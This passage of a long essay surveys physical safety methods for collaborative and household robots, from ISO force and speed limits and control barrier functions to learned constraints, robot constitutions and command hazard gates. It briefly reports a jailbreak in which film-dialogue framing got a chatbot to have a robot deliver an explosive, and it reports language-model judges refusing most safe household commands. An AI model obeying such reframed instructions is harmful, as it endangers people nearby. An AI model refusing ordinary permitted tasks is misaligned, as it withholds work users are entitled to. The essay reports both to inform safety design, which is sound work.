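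If the hand is resting against a table, it cannot move aside, so its mass is effectively infinite. μ then equals the robot's full 10 kilograms, and the permitted speed drops to 0.16 m/s. Zanella and colleagues point out that the collision model in ISO/TS 15066 omits this case. The specification sets lower force limits for sustained contact but still assumes that the body part can recoil. In this example, a designer who followed it could let the robot approach a trapped hand at four times the 0.16 m/s limit.

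For contact shorter than half a second, ISO doubles the force limits, except for the face and skull. The table gives the resulting speeds for the same arm and for a heavier one that carries a 20-kilogram bin and has an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The "trapped" column uses the lower force limit and assumes no recoil.

| Body part | 10 kg robot, brief knock | 10 kg robot, trapped | 40 kg robot, brief knock | 40 kg robot, trapped |
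|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 1.36 m/s | 0.16 m/s | 1.33 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| Chest | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s | 0.40 m/s | 0.14 m/s |
| Face | 0.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s | 0.12 m/s | 0.04 m/s |

A robot that cannot detect which part of the body it might hit has to use the limits for the face. For a common research arm with no gripper, Zanella and colleagues calculate a speed limit of about 0.15 m/s for a brief knock and 0.10 m/s if the person could be trapped. They find that the robot could move more than ten times faster if its limit were based on the body part it would hit, such as an arm or torso that is free to move, and on its actual effective mass in each posture. But that requires reliable tracking of people, which most industrial sites do not have.

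At 0.08 m/s, the heavier robot would need about 19 seconds to move a warehouse bin 1.5 metres. In 2014, Robohub said the safety rules were why robots working without cages carried at most 22 pounds and moved much more slowly than caged ones. A company can recover some of the speed by letting the robot move fast while nobody is near and slowing it to a contact-safe speed when somebody approaches, but this makes protection depend on detecting people again.

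### Pain thresholds and measured collisions

Most of the limits are based on a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. Pain starts well before injury, so the limits have a margin. There is less evidence for sudden knocks. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, found only a few suitable studies of impacts on volunteers, and the limits for brief contact rely on scaling factors. Since the Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, a designer cannot assume the same margin protects a toddler or a frail patient.

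The formula can be too cautious. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements of 2,250 collisions between three robot arms and a device that imitates the back of a hand. The formula limited one arm, the UR10e, to 0.26 m/s for a brief knock against a hand that cannot move. In some set-ups, robots stayed within the force limits at up to four times the prescribed speed. Soft padding reduced the peak force by about 40% when the target was free to move. The forces also varied with the direction of impact and the way the robot stopped, so Svarny and colleagues want designers to measure collisions on the actual installation.

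It can also be too lenient. Zanella and colleagues note that in some postures an arm's effective mass is larger than ISO's approximation, so the calculated speed limit is too high.

A robot marketed as collaborative can still be set to move too fast near people. The second strictest of the UR10e's four factory safety settings allows the tool to move at 0.75 m/s, nearly six times the 0.13 m/s that the formula gives for a trapped hand. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 moved away from the idea of a collaborative robot because designers can verify only a particular application as collaborative, with its tool, load and surroundings.

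Some researchers limit energy directly. In the hand example, the flesh is allowed to store at most F²/(2k) = 0.13 joules, roughly the energy of a 100-gram apple that has fallen 13 centimetres. One method is a virtual energy tank, a software count that starts at a fixed amount of energy. The program subtracts the energy the controller puts into movement and cuts the controller off when the count reaches zero. This also works for learned controllers. Zanella and colleagues cite a robot that learned its task by trial and error while staying within such a limit.

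But a long task needs a lot of energy, and a tank filled for it may never run low enough to restrain the robot. The robot could also release the energy in one burst. Newer designs therefore limit power, the rate at which energy flows, but Zanella and colleagues found that it is hard to enforce strict limits on energy and power at the same time with current methods.

Collision limits also don't cover much of what a care robot does. A patient may lean on a robot for several minutes, and prolonged or repeated pressure can strain joints and muscles without any collision. Existing standards do not address these injuries, so a designer of a walking aid can't look up a safe value in them.

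### Control barrier functions

Force limits make contact tolerable, whereas a control barrier function keeps the robot out of a dangerous state altogether. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or more in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. For a robot that must stay at least half a metre from a person, with d as the distance between them in metres,

h = d − 0.5

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. A system that starts in the safe region stays there if h never decreases at the region's edge. A filter that checked only the edge would let the robot rush up to half a metre and then demand an instant stop. Forbidding h to decrease anywhere would prevent the rush, but the robot could then never come any closer to a person than it already was. The condition used now lets h decrease,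 but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. Ames and colleagues allow a more general function in place of αh. If α = 1 per second and a person is standing still two metres away, then h = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the robot may approach at up to 1.5 m/s. At one metre it may approach at up to 0.5 m/s, and at half a metre it may not approach at all. A robot that always moves at the limit is 1.05 metres away after one second and 0.70 metres away after two, and it never reaches half a metre.

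The filter changes commands as little as possible. It takes the command u* from the main software and finds the permitted command u that minimises

½‖u − u*‖²

If the main software commands an approach at 2 m/s from two metres away, the filter reduces the speed to 1.5 m/s. It leaves a command to approach at 1 m/s unchanged, along with any movement away from the person. The filter does not depend on why the main software commanded a movement, so a designer can put it around a hand-written program or a trained model.

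Tests suggest this works quite well for avoiding obstacles. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) puts a barrier filter around a vision-language-action model without retraining it. On SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that adds obstacles to manipulation tasks, the share of runs without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot completed more tasks. The filter protects the whole arm and treats whatever the gripper holds as part of the arm. *VLPSA* also tests the filter on a real arm in cluttered scenes, with moving obstacles and people interfering.

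### What the guarantee assumes

Ames and colleagues prove that a robot whose commands always satisfy the condition stays in the safe set. The proof is about a mathematical model of the robot, so the condition protects people only as far as the model, the sensors and the definition of "unsafe" are right.

The model has to include what the motors can do. With α = 1, the robot in the example needs to brake at 1.5 m/s² from its starting speed, which the arm in the previous section could manage. With α = 3, it could approach at 4.5 m/s but would need to brake at 13.5 m/s², which few arms carrying a load could do. Commanding a motor also differs from commanding a speed, because a motor's force changes the robot's speed first and its distance from the person only later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to such filters, explains that the simple condition works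 only when the command affects dh/dt directly. Otherwise the filter cannot meet the condition by adjusting the command, and the designer needs a more complicated barrier function.

The robot must also be able to carry out at least one permitted command. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot must back away at 0.1 m/s when they are two metres apart and at 1.1 m/s when they are one metre apart. A robot with its back to a kitchen counter cannot do this.

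Errors in measuring distance change where the robot stops. If a camera overestimates the distance to a person by 20 centimetres, the robot stops 30 centimetres away instead of 50, and if the camera misses the person entirely, the filter does nothing. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that when something disturbs the robot, the guarantee covers only a relaxed version of the safe set. Ames and colleagues note that the condition pushes a robot that has left the set back towards it. That is good enough when the boundary is half a metre from a person, but if the boundary is the person's skin, a robot that has crossed it has already made contact.

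For a household robot, the hardest assumption to meet is that the unsafe set is correct. A robot that treats every object as an obstacle cannot pick anything up. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the model's attention, meaning which parts of the camera image it weighs most heavily, to infer which object the robot is about to grasp. The filter then stops treating that object as an obstacle. If the inference is wrong, the filter no longer protects against hitting an object the robot should avoid. The collisions that remained in the test by Wilkinson and colleagues presumably also came from failed assumptions, since there should have been none with a perfect model and perfect sensing.

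### Safety controllers and backup controllers

A filter stops working if the computer it shares with the main software freezes. Factories therefore put the most important functions on a safety-rated controller, a dedicated computer that runs a small program, checks itself for faults and brings the machine to a safe state if it finds one.

Engineers rate each safety function by performance level, from a to e, according to how reliably it works, even when parts fail. At level d, the average probability of a dangerous failure is below one in a million per hour. A fleet of 150 robots working 20 hours a day runs for about 1.1 million hours a year, so at that limit each safety function would fail dangerously about once a year across the fleet. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the safety controller in Digit, a walking warehouse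 robot, provides functions at level d. Digit also has a communication link designed for safety signals.

The rating covers failures of the controller and its sensors but not the designer's choice of limits, so a level-d controller can reliably enforce a stopping distance that is too short.

A safety layer can also hand control to a backup controller, a simple program for bringing the robot to a safe state. The designer defines which states are allowed and, within them, a smaller set in which the robot can remain safely. A monitor lets the main software issue any command as long as the backup could still bring the robot into the smaller set without leaving the allowed states. Suppose an arm moves towards a wall at 2 m/s, and the backup needs 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². The arm travels 0.2 metres before braking and 1 metre while braking, so the monitor has to switch to the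 backup while the arm is at least 1.2 metres from the wall.

Enforcing a few physical limits through a backup controller lets an engineer check a short program instead of a large model, but the backup has to suit the task. Braking is enough for an empty arm, but if the robot is carrying soup, the backup has to slow it gently and find somewhere to put the bowl, which requires more knowledge than simply stopping.

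### Whether learned software may carry a safety function

Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* that trained models should help robots navigate but never control whether a robot stops for a worker. Engineers can't assign a performance level without knowing how a system behaves when something goes wrong, and nobody fully knows this for a trained model. An error in a 3,000-pound vehicle could kill somebody. Bearman wants a separate layer with defined, verifiable logic that monitors proximity, speed limits and emergency conditions, and works even when the navigation software has misread the scene.

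Bearman is chief administrative and safety officer at Vecna Robotics, according to MarketScale's *Robot safety is a survival skill not a perk*. Vecna sells self-driving vehicles to warehouses, and wheeled vehicles can follow this rule more easily than the humanoids that compete with them. The argument may still be right despite this commercial interest. Laser scanners can miss things too, but engineers know fairly well how and when they fail.

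The rule is practical where a simple sensor can measure the danger. A vehicle can stop for anything in its path without identifying it. But Digit 5, the version intended to work without barriers, has to tell people from pillars, and Agility Robotics plans to run this detection on an Nvidia computing platform. The company is also helping to write ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification for AI in safety functions, so it evidently expects trained models to perform some of these functions.

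No simple sensor detects semantic hazards such as peanuts or medicine, so a designer who follows Bearman's rule has to either leave these hazards outside the safety function or not give the robot the task. One compromise is to let a trained model add restrictions but never remove them. The model could stop a robot that the scanner would have let continue, but could not cancel the scanner's stop. A mistake by the model would then usually only waste time, except where stopping is itself dangerous.

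### Hazards created by stopping

Machine designers distinguish several ways to stop. Svarny and colleagues describe the standard categories, and each can cause its own trouble:

| Stop category | What the machine does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately while each joint brakes as fast as it can | The arm can leave its planned path, and a walking robot falls |
| 1 | Slows down under power, then switches the power off | Stopping may take longer, and a walking robot has to reach a stable position first |
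| 2 | Slows down and stands still with the power on | A fault could start it moving again, so a safety system has to monitor it |

A safeguard can add a hazard, as Digit's external safety controller did by making the robot fall over if the connection failed. Stopping when the connection is lost is the cautious choice for an arm bolted to the floor, but a walking robot needs something like the category 1 stop that Agility added later, which also works when communication fails.

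That solution needs a working power supply. A walking robot whose battery runs out can fall next to a worker or across an exit, as EHS Today points out. The robot can sit down when its battery runs low, but not after a sudden electrical fault.

Even a stable robot can do harm by stopping halfway through a task. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, wants engineers to define approved "exit states", the conditions in which a robot may end an action when it loses permission to continue, and to test the robot by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what it does with the plan. If a robot freezes while pouring hot oil, for example, the oil keeps flowing, so the robot should tilt the pan back before it stops, just as the arm with the cup of water in an earlier section should have braked more gently.

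The need for exit states weakens the claim that physical limits can replace a list. In the warehouse, an engineer can write an exit for each step of moving a bin, such as lowering the bin onto the nearest shelf. In a kitchen, a user may request a task that no engineer has divided into steps, so a person or the robot's software has to work out how to abandon it safely while the robot is holding a pan.

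### What a slow and gentle robot can still do

Limits on speed and force deal well with four of the twelve hazards in the table near the beginning: the two kinds of contact in the warehouse, the arm striking someone in the kitchen and, if the robot limits how hard it pushes, the door closing on the cat. They would also make an unexpected restart less dangerous, but they do little about the other seven hazards.

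Sharp objects are a problem even for limits on contact force. These limits assume a contact area of about one square centimetre, and Zanella and colleagues show that the permitted speed is proportional to this area, because a smaller area concentrates the same force. A screwdriver tip of 0.05 square centimetres would reduce the permitted speed for contact with a free hand from 0.68 to 0.03 m/s. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, an expert concludes that a force-limited robot handling a knife is not an acceptable collaborative application and needs a guard. A home robot that puts away cutlery would have to recognise the knife before it could apply a stricter limit.

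A load can also carry far more energy than the arm is allowed to. A 20-kilogram bin that falls one metre releases 196 joules, about 1,500 times the limit for a hand in the earlier example. Some objects can hurt people without hitting them. EHS Today describes a 2018 accident at a New Jersey fulfilment centre, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent during normal operation. More than 50 workers received treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. Bearman's remedy is to assess the risks at each site before the robot arrives, so even a defender of a simple, separate safety layer relies on people to list hazards.

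Designers can add more physical limits, such as a heat sensor that could stop the robot from handing anyone an object above 50 degrees, or a tilt limit that could keep liquids in their containers. Designers wouldn't have to list every object these rules cover. But a cook may want to take a hot pan from the robot by its cool handle, and the robot has to tilt a kettle to make tea. George Pappas, a robotics researcher quoted in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, notes that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto a hand is not. A limit on force, speed or tilt permits both or forbids both, unless the robot can also distinguish the mug from the hand.

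## The case for learning what is dangerous

A babysitter in an unfamiliar house will move a knife away from the edge of the table, keep tea towels off the hob and check that a drink has cooled before giving it to a child. The babysitter learned about these hazards from years of small accidents, warnings and watching other people, not from a list. Some researchers argue that robots can get much of the same knowledge from examples, people's feedback, or models trained on huge amounts of text and images. They want robots to use learned constraints, which are safety constraints that a program infers from such sources rather than ones people write by hand.

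A robot that has learned what is dangerous could tell a mug from a hand before pouring, which it could not do with only limits on force or tilt. Learning would also give it a source of the everyday facts that Dennett doubted a small set of axioms could supply.

### Learning from people who stop the robot

People can often see that a robot is doing something dangerous without being able to define what makes it dangerous. A program can use this ability by learning from demonstrations. If a skilled person carrying a cup of water goes the long way round a laptop, the program can infer that the short way is forbidden. But many of these methods assume that the demonstrator otherwise acts optimally and that the program is given the demonstrator's goal.

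*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires less work from people. Someone watches the robot, usually in simulation, and stops it when it starts to do something unsafe. At each stop, the program records the robot's state, such as its position, tilt and speed. Later, it raises an alarm whenever the robot's state is too close to a recorded one.

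"Too close" needs a number, and conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing it. Suppose there are N recorded stops. For each one, the program calculates the distance to the nearest other stop, and then sorts these N distances from smallest to largest. If the designer is willing to miss a fraction ε of future dangerous states, the alarm distance is the k-th smallest, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

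and the brackets mean rounding up. With 25 stops and a permitted miss rate of 20%, k = ⌈26 × 0.8⌉ = 21, so the program uses the 21st smallest distance. The next dangerous state is as likely as any of the recorded ones to be unusually far from its neighbours. It therefore has at most about 5 chances in 26, or 19%, of lying beyond the alarm distance.

The guarantee holds for any way of measuring distance, although a poor measure causes more false alarms. It assumes that the recorded dangerous states are independent of each other and that future ones come from the same distribution. The guarantee is an average over many possible sets of recordings, so one unlucky set can do worse.

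Guaranteeing a low miss rate takes a lot of data. With N recorded stops, the smallest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), which is about 4% for 25 stops. To guarantee that the alarm misses no more than one dangerous state in a thousand, a designer would need at least 999 recorded stops. Collecting that many may be possible in simulation, but nobody would do it by letting children be scalded.

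Feldman and colleagues tested the alarm on a simulated drone whose controller did not know about four obstacles in a room. The drone crashed in 52% of its flights. After they fitted the alarm to 25 crashes with a permitted miss rate of 20%, none of 50 test flights ended in a collision, although the alarm often went off. They also tried it on a drone that used a camera to steer through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. The alarm's average miss rate on other flights stayed below the permitted level.

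An alarm helps only if the robot then has something safe to do. When the simulated drone responded by steering towards the path of an earlier safe flight, its collision rate fell from 52% to 14%. When it treated the suspect region as off limits instead, the rate fell only to 32%. The drone went around the places where it had crashed before and hit the corners of the obstacles. The constraint had changed the drone's behaviour, so its new crashes did not resemble the recorded ones and the guarantee did not cover them.

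People also disagree about what is dangerous. A grandparent may want a robot to keep farther away than a teenager does. Feldman and colleagues suggest checking whether an alarm fitted to the times one person stopped the robot also covers the times the other did. If it doesn't, the robot can keep both alarms and respond when either goes off.

### A sponge, a cup of water and a laptop

Feedback requires somebody to see the danger at least once, preferably in simulation, but a language model can supply a constraint before anything has gone wrong. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety filter that lets a robot arm carry a dry sponge over a laptop but makes it carry a cup of water around the laptop.

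The system builds a three-dimensional map from 50 to 200 camera images and labels the objects in it. For each object, it asks GPT-4o, a language model, about 12 spatial relations, such as whether it would be unsafe to hold a cup above or under a laptop. It also asks whether the arm should be more cautious near the object and whether the arm may rotate what it is holding. It asks about each spatial relation several times and takes the majority answer.

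To enforce "not above the laptop", the filter then extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the robot's workspace, and a control barrier function keeps the gripper out of the resulting column. Where the model flags a need for caution, the filter makes the arm approach the boundary more slowly. In one demonstration, it cut the permitted approach speed to a quarter of the normal one.

Brunke and colleagues had people steer a robot arm by remote control along 40 paths in three scenes. With a filter that prevented only collisions, the arm broke the semantic constraints up to 65% of the time, depending on the scene and object. With the semantic filter, it never broke them. In a real kitchen, the semantic filter also stopped trained controllers from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. In a separate bottle-carrying test, people completed 132 deliveries an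 hour with the filter and 120 without it.

The researchers counted only violations of constraints that the language model had produced, so the zero shows that the filter enforces the constraints it is given, but not that the list is complete. To test completeness, they compared the model's answers with more than 50 constraints they had written themselves. When they asked one question at a time, the model found 99% of these, but 40% of the constraints it proposed were unnecessary. When they asked for all the constraints at once, it found only 78%, and 71% of its proposals were unnecessary. The 99% is probably optimistic, because they had adjusted the wording of their questions until the accuracy was good enough on this same set.

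Unnecessary constraints are a better error than missing ones, since most only make the arm take a longer route. But they accumulate in a crowded kitchen, and a robot forbidden to pass over most of the worktop could have no route left.

### Rules that the robot makes as it goes

The map in that system describes a scene in which only the robot moves anything. CORE, presented in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, makes its rules while the robot moves through a place it has never seen. CORE guides a mobile robot, so its rules concern where the robot may go.

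A vision-language model identifies whatever matters for safety in the camera image and pairs it with one of four spatial terms. For a wet-floor sign it might output AROUND(sign), meaning that the area around the sign is dangerous. For a row of traffic cones it might output BETWEEN(cones), because people use such a row to close off an area, even though a robot could walk through the gaps. A second model finds the sign or the cones in the image. The program then widens the area around the sign, or fills in the space between the cones, and projects the result onto a grid of 20-centimetre squares on the floor.

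Each square collects evidence over time. If n_safe observations have marked it as safe and n_unsafe as unsafe, the estimated probability that it is safe is

n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe)

and the robot may enter only if this is at least 0.5. A square that the system has marked as safe three times and unsafe five times scores 0.375, so a barrier filter keeps the robot out.

Ravichandran and colleagues compared CORE with three alternatives in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential street. Each method had 60 attempts. In half of them the ordinary controller steered the robot towards a dangerous place, and the filter had to keep it away. In the other half the route was safe, and the filter had to let the robot through.

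| Source of the rules | Dangerous routes prevented | Safe routes completed | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rules for the site, supplied in advance | 96.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| CORE, from camera images | 93.3% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| A language model, before seeing the site | 16.6% | 93.3% | 55.0% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

The comparison between 95% and 55% is the main evidence that a robot should make rules on the spot. But the rules that scored 55% came from a language model that had no information about the site, and most were generic rules about avoiding hazard signs. An engineer who had walked around the warehouse would have written something closer to the correct rules, which did slightly better than CORE. The results therefore fit both sides of the argument about lists, because written rules are at least as good as rules made on the spot when their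 author knows the site, and much worse when the author does not.

In the 30 four-legged robot trials mentioned earlier, CORE succeeded 26 times. Only one of the four failures came from a bad rule, which was too cautious. Two of the failures happened in the 15 attempts on dangerous routes.

Some failures in the simulated trials also happened because the right rule arrived too late. The vision-language model took 4.1 seconds to answer, during which a robot walking at 1 m/s would cover about four metres. A smaller model answered in 2.2 seconds but was right on 75% of test images, compared with 88% for the larger one. Leaving out the written reasoning before each answer saved time, but the model's accuracy dropped from 85% to 77% in identifying dangerous areas and from 91% to 61% in identifying safe ones.

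Ravichandran and colleagues also calculate a guarantee that the robot will complete at least 90% of its journeys without entering an unsafe area. The guarantee depends on how reliably the model detects danger at different distances, which they estimated from the 100 test images. It also assumes that the system detects each dangerous area before the robot enters it. Even if the estimate and the assumption are correct, a robot making 20 journeys a day could enter an unsafe area on two of them and stay within the guarantee. Better models should improve the figure, since those used in this study and the one by Brunke and colleagues are now well out of date.

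### Constitutions written from pictures

The constraints in CORE apply only while the robot is in that corridor, but a robot constitution is meant to last longer. It is a set of principles in ordinary language that a model reads before judging whether a proposed action is acceptable. Anthropic and other companies use similar documents for chatbots.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) generates the principles from data. A model uses images of real scenes to write rules about what a robot should avoid in them. This produces far too many rules, so a program merges those that overlap. The model then searches for situations in which a rule would give the wrong answer and amends the rule to cover them. People can read and edit the result.

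The amendments address the problem of exceptions. For the earlier rule against opening the medicine cupboard while a child is in the room, a model searching for counterexamples might well generate the case of a child who needs an inhaler, and add an exception for urgent medical need. It can do this for thousands of rules, which no committee has time to do. But the search for exceptions has no natural end, as McCarthy's story about the rowing boat showed, and each amendment makes the constitution longer.

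To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built ASIMOV, a benchmark of 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions based on real scenes and hospital injury reports. With the best generated constitution, a model's judgments agreed with people's in 84.3% of cases, a higher rate than with constitutions written by people or with none. The model still disagreed with people in about one case in six.

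The main advantage of a constitution may be that people can inspect it. If a robot refuses to bring a diabetic user some juice, an engineer can look for the rule responsible and edit it. Nobody can do that with the numbers inside a neural network. The edit only works if the model interprets the new wording as the engineer intended, so vague words are still a problem.

### A hazard analysis for every command

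A language model can also analyse the hazards of each command as it arrives. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SafeGate. They designed it because ordinary constraint checks find only what an engineer thought to check for and are "structurally blind to everything else".

Suppose a user says "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". The model first assesses the command alone and identifies hot liquid as a scalding hazard. It then adds the surroundings, which may include toys on the floor. Finally, it adds the available information about the user and the recipient. If the daughter's age is not available, the model has to record it as unknown instead of treating her as an adult. These three levels, with four kinds of hazard at each, make up the twelve combinations mentioned earlier.

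A program, not the model, makes the final decision. It matches each hazard to a human-written template of the conditions that would prevent the harm, then applies fixed rules. It rejects a command with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, and prompts the user for any critical information that is missing, such as the daughter's age. If every hazard has a template and no critical information is missing, it authorises the command and turns the templates into a contract that a monitor checks during the task.

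Obi and colleagues concede that no library of templates can cover every hazard in a home. When the model finds a hazard without a template, the system withholds permission and asks the user to create one. This is better than ignoring the hazard, but it leaves a family member to write a safety specification while the task is on hold.

The researchers tested SafeGate on 230 commands they had classified as safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared it with two language models that judged each command directly, and with two systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that check commands or plans against constraints.

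| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot ask |

The two language models were safe but nearly useless as household help, since they hesitated over commands such as bringing a towel from a shelf. SafeGate's structure seems to have mostly fixed this, but it may also have made the system too confident. The right response to ambiguous commands was to ask, and SafeGate asked less than a third of the time. Obi and colleagues say that it resolved some of the other ambiguous commands by reasoning, but that this part needs more work.

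In 30 simulated household scenarios, SafeGate blocked every dangerous command, while RoboGuard let 28 through. The scenarios included harmless objects that were dangerous in combination, missing information, and actions that went smoothly but left a hazard behind. A list of rules does worst in these situations. However, the researchers chose the scenarios themselves, and the trials on a real robot produced only qualitative results.

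Analyzing the command is not enough to predict what the arm will do. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot can produce a sensible plan and then act against it, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. SafeGate's monitor checks conditions before and after each action and halts the robot if a condition is not met. This catches some mismatches, but a robot can spill coffee during an action, and halting can also be dangerous.

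### Avoiding anything unfamiliar

All these methods need some knowledge of the danger. A robot could instead avoid anything it has not encountered before. Biologists call this behaviour neophobia in animals, and *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* (Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues, 2022) argues that robots should copy it when a failure would be much worse than a detour.

One example is a drone that inspects water tunnels several kilometres long, out of contact with its operators. If it crashes, the operators lose the drone and never find out what it hit. If it turns back when it detects something odd, they can look at the pictures and, if the object is harmless, tell the drone to ignore it next time.

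The drone needs a way to measure how unusual an image is. Mantegazza and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, on images of normal surroundings. The network gets good at reconstructing what it has seen often, so a large error suggests that the image contains something unusual, and no one has to specify which hazards to look for.

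The tests used more than 200,000 images from tunnels, a factory and the corridors of a university basement. The measure was the chance that the detector rates an unusual image as more anomalous than a normal one, and guessing would get 0.5. The best version averaged 0.82. It scored 0.95 for mist and 1.00 for a dirty or badly tilted camera, which affect the whole image. It did no better than guessing for screws on the floor (0.48) and cables hanging from the ceiling (0.44), and scored only 0.67 for a person in the corridor. This version shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels, so small objects almost disappeared. More modern detectors would probably do better.

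Whether to avoid an unfamiliar thing depends on the costs. If p is the probability that it is dangerous, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of avoiding it, then avoiding it is worthwhile when

p × L > c

For the drone, L is large and c is an extra flight. In a home, c is small for one interruption, but new things turn up constantly. Suppose a robot sees 1,000 different scenes a day, one of which is dangerous. A detector considerably better than the one above might catch 80% of the dangerous scenes and wrongly flag 5% of the others. It would raise about 50 false alarms a day and one real alarm every day or so, and most families would switch it off within a week.

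Feldman and colleagues ran into the same problem with their simulated drone. For comparison, they set the alarm to go off whenever the drone was far from any recorded safe flight. This performed poorly because safe new starting positions were often far from the recorded ones.

A robot that avoids only what is unfamiliar also misses dangers it sees every day, such as a knife, a lit burner or a bottle of bleach in a kitchen. Avoiding the unfamiliar could still be useful as a backup, especially if the robot slows down or asks somebody instead of stopping work.

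### Combining several safeguards

Each of these methods fails too often to be a robot's only protection. In *Beyond alignment*, published in *Science Robotics*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) therefore argue for layers of safeguards that take context into account. According to the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics lab, where several of them work, they propose three kinds: explicit principles such as constitutions, checks at several stages between the command and the movement, and training on data about which actions are safe.

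Part of the researchers' reason is that people can trick these models. In one case, presenting the instructions as film dialogue got a chatbot to have a robot deliver an explosive device, despite the manufacturer's safeguards. Hamed Hassani, one of the researchers, says, "Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end." The same trick might also defeat a constitution given to that model, but a later check that looks only at the planned movement and the people nearby would not have to process the dialogue.

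How much the layers help depends on whether they fail together. If three checks each miss one hazard in ten, and their errors are unrelated, all three will miss only one in a thousand:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If all three use the same camera image and the same model, they could still miss nearly one in ten. Tsai and colleagues warn of this, describing a planner, a monitor and a controller that all work as designed but rely on the same outdated picture of the room. So an engineer who adds a second model to check the first should measure how often both are wrong about the same scene.

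Barez, another co-author of the paper, wants some layers that "don't depend on the AI being right". His examples are zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. Learning would then supplement the physical limits in the previous section. This seems the most sensible arrangement, because a force limit can still protect someone when the model is wrong about the scene. But no physical limit covers peanuts or medicine, so the learned layers would have to be right on their own in those cases.

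### Whether a trained model is only a hidden list

Someone who thinks that no list can cover an open setting can make the same objection to learned constraints. A model has been trained on text saying that tissues burn and that bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas. Perhaps it has only stored a much longer list than an engineer could write, and will fail on any hazard missing from that list. This would be worse than a written list in one respect, because nobody could read it to find the gaps.

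Parts of the systems above are lists. The filter by Brunke and colleagues labels every object from a fixed set of categories and has 12 spatial relations. CORE has four spatial terms, and SafeGate has its templates. These lists limit how a robot can use the information it has. With the lamp whose cord has caught around a pitcher, the language model might predict that moving the lamp would pull the pitcher over, but none of CORE's four terms can express that, and neither can a rule about where the gripper may go.

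Like a list of rules, a system that learns from feedback can miss hazards that were left out. In one experiment, Feldman and colleagues fitted their alarm only to flights that began in one half of the room, with a permitted miss rate of 5%. The actual miss rate rose significantly as more of the test flights began in the other half, where the drone hit different obstacles. When a quarter of the flights used for fitting began there, the miss rate stayed near 5%, even when the frequency of each kind of crash changed.

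The complaint would be wrong only if a learned constraint gave the right answer in situations that differ from its training examples in ways that affect safety, and did so because the robot had detected what makes the situation dangerous. A robot that refuses to move any lamp near glass would protect the pitcher, but only by following a crude rule that happens to work.

Tsai and colleagues propose a test that can separate the two. The experimenter sets up the table twice, with the same lamp, pitcher and request, and changes only whether the cord can pull the pitcher over. The robot passes if it protects the pitcher when the cord is caught and moves the lamp normally when the cord is free. A robot that always refuses fails every pair, as does one that never notices cords. A robot that decides by coin toss passes a quarter of them on average. If a robot passed most pairs involving relationships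 absent from its training, it would be hard to argue that it was consulting a list.

It is fairer to test learned constraints on new combinations of known facts than on new facts. A robot that has learned that cords can pull things and pitchers can break has the facts it needs to work out the lamp case. But if a company starts selling a cleaning tablet that gives off a poisonous gas when it touches orange juice, the robot can't discover this by reasoning about ordinary tablets. A babysitter wouldn't know either, unless the packet carried a warning. Learned constraints can therefore cover some hazards that nobody listed, but not every hazard.

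The experiments so far only partly answer the complaint. CORE worked in places for which it had no map or prepared rules, which a list of specific places could not do. But traffic cones, forklifts and wet-floor signs are common in photographs and text, and people put out cones and signs to warn strangers of danger. The kitchen examples, metal in a microwave and a spray can on a stove, are also standard warnings. These results show that a robot can apply familiar safety knowledge in a new place, but they are much weaker evidence about dangers that come without a sign. It is also hard to prove that a situation is new to a large model, because its training data is too big to check by hand.

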